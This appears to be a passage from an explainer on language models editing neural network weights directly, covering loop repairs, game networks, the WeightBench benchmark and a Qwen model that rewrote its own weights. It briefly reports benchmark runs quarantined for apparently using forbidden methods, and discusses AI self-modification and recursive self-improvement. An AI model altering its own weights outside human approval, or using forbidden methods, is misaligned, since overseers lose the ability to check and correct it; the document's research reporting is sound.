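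For example, suppose the token that continues a loop has a score of 4 and the token that leaves it has a score of 2. The probability of each token is proportional to e raised to its score, so the model continues the loop 88% of the time. Halving both scores lowers this to 73%, and the model soon leaves the loop.

Kundu tested the rescaling alone. It raised the MATH-500 score to between 20.9% and 22.1%, about a third of the full gain, and accounted for nearly all of the gain on IFEval. Adjusting the temperature would probably give much of that benefit without changing any weights. Goworek and colleagues cite Pyke's similar criticism of the MIT result. Pyke found that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

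Two unrelated edits stopped the loops, so a higher score doesn't show that an editor has found what causes the loops. The direction Astra removed may well contribute to the repetition, but Claude did at least as well without removing it.

### Removing an obstacle and adding a skill

After Astra's edit, the share of Qwen's MATH-500 answers that ended before the token limit rose from 7.0% to 66.9%, and the share that were correct rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Accuracy rose because many more answers finished, not because finished answers became more reliable. Qwen could already solve these problems, but the loops kept it from reaching an answer.

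The four-weight network shows the difference between a blocked skill and a missing one. Setting v1 to zero makes the network return 0 for every positive input. Setting v1 back to 2 repairs it, because w1 still detects positive numbers. But changing a single weight can't make the network respond only to numbers above 5, because neither hidden unit detects those numbers specifically.

The MIT team tried the same kind of repair on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and got no significant improvement in maths. The Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that the model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one local fault. Kundu's attempt on the same model lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

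### Repairing and writing game-playing networks

Small control networks are easier to repair because an editor can work out the complete strategy. The MIT team gave Astra a network that drives a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalls. In one reply, Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

Kundu's repairs had similar success. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% for a network that never got its car up a hill, and from 0% to 85.6% for one that hovered instead of landing a spacecraft. But every repaired network implements a textbook controller, so Claude translated a known solution into weights without having to discover what was wrong with the network's own strategy.

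In another MIT experiment, Astra wrote the weights of networks that play three simple arcade games, starting with every weight at zero. It had the rules and source code but could not run anything. The comparison networks were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column shows Astra's scores when Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment.

| Game | Astra, MIT | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps | Astra, repeated |
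|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 | 514, 550 and 307 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 | 26 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 | 66 |

Astra's large lead in Breakout is partly due to a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues point out that a well-tuned PPO network has scored about 679 on this version of the game, though possibly under different conditions. On the other two games, the PPO networks that the MIT team trained for longer already beat Astra's.

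Astra wrote new Breakout networks rather than just recalling a stored one. Goworek and colleagues asked it for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, neither of which exists elsewhere. The new networks averaged 515 on both versions, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on them.

The networks that language models write work like compiled programs. In Astra's Breakout network, two units track which way the ball is moving and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle there, and the network ignores the bricks. Earlier models could write such a strategy in Python but not in weights. Claude Opus 5's Python program for Breakout scored 580, while the network it wrote scored about 31.

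This approach works badly when nobody can state the rules. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits without seeing any images. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size reached 96.7%.

Go lies in between, because its rules are simple but good play is hard to describe. The MIT team asked Astra to write a network for a 9 by 9 board. Without running the network, Astra produced one that beat two small PPO networks. With 50 batches of 128 practice games, it produced one that beat a PPO network of equal size trained on 20 million games. In Kundu's version, Claude wrote a network of 1.48 million weights without using practice games, and it won 85% to 94% of its games against each of three PPO networks. These opponents were much weaker, though, and the largest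 had trained on only 0.71 million games.

Writing factual knowledge into weights is harder still. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, gave three language models ten example science questions and asked them to write a model that could answer more of them. When Claude Opus 5.5 had to fill in a small two-layer transformer, the result got 36.1% right, where guessing among four options gives 25%. When the language models could choose the design, all three wrote a table of facts with a fixed lookup procedure. Claude's best table reached 54.4%, far below the 82.1% of Qwen3.5-0.8B after ordinary fine-tuning on 3,358 questions. A practical advantage of the table is that each answer can be traced to a few written facts. Removing one fact changed about one answer in the test of 3,530 questions.

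### WeightBench

The experiments so far used a few tasks that researchers had picked by hand. WeightBench has 42, on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. Marasini and colleagues divide them into five tracks: reading weights, fixing faults, recognising impossible edits, writing networks from zero, and compressing networks without data. The score for each task is

gain · e^(−2.23·damage) · (1 − 0.1·edit size) · (1 − 0.1·compute used)

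All four quantities lie between 0 and 1. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved, and the damage is the drop in performance on unrelated tests. A drop of 10 percentage points on those tests lowers the score by 20%, while using the whole edit or compute allowance lowers it by only 10%.

| Track | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
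|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Fixing | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 |
| Impossible edits | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Writing | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
| Compression | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| Quarantined runs | 7 of 78 | 1 of 77 | 11 of 77 | 13 of 42 | 7 of 38 |

GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four of the 13 fixing tasks, all of them repairs of models that loop, so its score for that track isn't fully comparable.

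In the impossible-edits track, a model has to tell whether a network's skill is blocked or missing. Some tasks would require knowledge the network never learned, and the model should refuse them, while others are difficult but possible. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, which Marasini and colleagues equate with random guessing, and the other two models scored lower. A model that can't tell these cases apart may attempt impossible repairs or give up on feasible ones.

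The benchmark's software quarantines any run that appears to use a forbidden method, such as gradient descent or unauthorised forward passes. These runs score zero until a person reviews them, and nobody had reviewed any when the paper appeared, so the scores are lower bounds. This matters most for DeepSeek, which had almost a third of its runs quarantined.

Marasini and colleagues conclude that no agent repaired a language model nearly as well as gradient descent did. The comparison is demanding because the reference solutions for half of the 42 tasks used information or methods that the agents did not have. Those solutions show that better repairs exist, but an agent might be unable to find them from the weights.

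How easily a language model can edit a network also depends on how that network was trained. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, scored more than 2,600 edits of image classifiers. One task was to correct a frequent confusion between two classes without affecting other predictions. Astra's net score was 0.46 on normally trained networks and 0.79 on networks whose training included rehearsals of such edits. The rehearsals used rank-1 changes to the final layer, much like ROME's, because Claude had mostly made such edits in an earlier trial. On four of the nine combinations of dataset, task and network, normally trained networks were already easy to edit and the special training added little.

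### Installing new skills

In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) claim that weight-space programming can add skills to a network as well as unblock existing ones. In their method, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a program that reads the network's weights, measures its activations and computes the edit. Claude can test up to eight versions, and the method keeps the one that most improves the new skill without noticeably damaging old ones.

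Their clearest test uses a small transformer that translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In its training data, "jump" appeared only on its own, and the transformer got every longer command with "jump" wrong. Given the grammar of the commands, Claude wrote a program that changed 257 weights. The program moved the vector for "jump" to the average of the vectors for "walk", "look" and "run", and connected it to the jumping action. Accuracy on the longer commands rose from 0.0% to 99.8%, and accuracy on the old ones did not change.

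In another test, a network could walk to a named object in a simulated room but could not pick it up. Given eight demonstrations, Claude raised the network's success rate at picking up the object from 0.0% to 98.4%. Gradient descent on the same demonstrations reached at most 1.1% when the network had to keep its old skill.

These behaviours are new, but they rely heavily on the networks' existing abilities. The transformer could already combine "twice" with other verbs, and the edit made it treat "jump" as one of them. The first comparison with fine-tuning also depends on the information supplied. When Li and colleagues used the grammar to generate ordinary training examples, gradient descent reached 99.6%, though it changed 152,718 weights.

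Keeping the program also means it can be reused on separately trained copies of a network. Li and colleagues took ten programs that made a Vision Transformer more robust to noise or low contrast and ran them on five such copies. On average, each program kept between 83% and 110% of its original gain. Copying the finished weight changes instead gave almost no gain, as we would expect from permutation symmetry.

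*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) studies simpler skills, such as naming a country's capital, giving the opposite of a word or doubling a number. Qwen2.5-0.5B can do these tasks when its prompt contains 16 worked examples, which is known as in-context learning, but it almost always fails without them. Four language models received the examples and had to edit Qwen's weights so that it no longer needed them.

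In most runs, the editor measured how the examples shift Qwen's activations at the end of the prompt and wrote this shift into the weights. The most compact edits use a few hidden units that were almost inactive before. Each unit's incoming weights detect the format of the prompt, and its outgoing weights add the shift. Skianis and Likas call this shift in activations a task vector, a term that in model merging means a difference between weights.

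| Method | Finished runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning, four methods | 86.5–88.2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because the fine-tuning methods always finished, and Claude Opus 5.5 falls behind in that column. The editors could also add examples from their own knowledge. When Skianis and Likas forbade this, Astra's accuracy fell to 81.0%, below all four fine-tuning methods, while Gemini stayed within 2.5 points of them.

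How well the edits worked also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt used a question-and-answer format, Claude Fable 5.1's version scored 13%, compared with 89% for putting examples in the prompt and 48% for one of the fine-tuning methods. In a separate condition where the researchers announced that they would test four wordings, average accuracy over the four rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%.

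Qwen could already do these tasks with examples in its prompt, so the edits mostly switched on existing skills. Gemini came closer to adding a skill when it received only the questions, without answers. For the two arithmetic tasks, it built circuits that calculate digit by digit and were right on every unseen number. But each circuit took about ten million weights, and Qwen's perplexity on ordinary text rose to 34 with one circuit and 752,686 with the other, so the second model could no longer handle normal language. For capitals, opposites and translation, Gemini stored the answers one by one, and accuracy on unseen items was between 0% and 17%.

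### A model that edited itself

In all these experiments, the editor was a different model from the one it edited, and usually much larger. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights. In each session, it received its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python workspace that blocked gradient descent. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or read its activations. The software also blocked changes to the output layer and the final normalisation, which rules out the temperature effect in Kundu's experiment.

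Fan and colleagues used two versions of the procedure. In the version with the larger gains, the software tests the finished edit once on practice problems the model hasn't seen, and the model then submits or withdraws the edit. Over eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The original model solved 57.2% of 490 new problems. The edit from session 2 raised this to 61.3% and the edit from session 8 to 63.8%. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the newspaper's automated newsroom, the other submitted edit gained 0.5 points, which was not significant. In the version without the extra test, the model's edit gained 1.1 points.

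Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Fan and colleagues stress that the model in use got better and never worse over the sessions, but three independent attempts have a one in six chance of coming out in rising order.

Much of the improvement again seems to come from removing an obstacle, in this case failures such as running out of tokens before giving an answer. The instructions called for an edit that would reduce these failures, and they were less frequent after the best edits. In one example, the original model repeated a sentence 549 times and never answered, while the edited model finished.

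The team also tested whether the model could repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix with random numbers 200 times as large as normal, which left the copy able to solve almost nothing. The undamaged model was told only that some values were corrupt. It found the matrix and wrote new values without seeing the originals. On six sets of image questions, the repaired copy recovered 83% of the original model's accuracy. It did less well on maths, where it solved 33% of the test problems. The damage was probably not very hard to find, since comparing the sizes of the rows would reveal it.

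Smaller models of the same family failed at both tasks. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit. The one with 4 billion withdrew its edits to itself after they reduced its accuracy to zero in its own tests, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that also reduced its accuracy to zero. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability emerges with scale, but they tested only four sizes of one model family. The Rio Times found no independent replication by 26 November 2026.

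### Cheaper debugging or faster self-improvement

This work can be read as making faulty models cheaper to fix. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* suggests that language models could repair networks much as programmers edit source code. Kundu spent only $83.38 on API calls for all ten experiments, and each session behind Fan and colleagues' largest gains took only a few hours on one graphics processor. The MIT repair of Qwen took longer, about 20.3 hours according to Inc. Russia. A small edit is also easy to store and undo.

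The savings are less clear where fine-tuning is an option. Skianis and Likas found that fine-tuning was about as accurate as the language models' edits when both used the same examples. Even a small edit can also do hidden damage. In their study, Gemini's edits lowered Qwen's accuracy on the other tasks by 13 points on average, and two of the harmful edits changed only 4,478 weights. Direct editing makes the most sense when one fault blocks a skill the model already has, but an engineer would still need to test the repaired model broadly.

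Others see this work as the beginning of AI systems that improve themselves. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* predicts that frontier models will eventually change their own weights without human involvement, and treats the MIT results as a sign that this is possible. Fan and colleagues call self-editing "a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement", in which each improved model makes the next improvement. Their evidence is the most direct, because their model had no help from a stronger one. The abilities have also grown quickly. In Goworek and colleagues' tests, models from late 2025 could not write working game networks, but Astra could by September 2026.

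But nobody has yet shown the repeated improvement that this prediction requires. Goworek and colleagues note that the MIT post didn't test self-improvement, and the Hindustan Times points out that the models Astra repaired were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fan and colleagues' gains came from separate attempts on the same starting model. A stronger test would start each session from the model that the previous session produced, and check whether accuracy keeps rising once the model has stopped looping. If most of the gain comes from completing previously unfinished answers, accuracy should level off when nearly all answers finish.

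The Rio Times reports that Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every new version a model makes of itself, after it has been tested for safety as well as performance. Their experiments measured only accuracy and whether the model finished its answers, so the results do not show whether the edits changed how the model responds to harmful requests.
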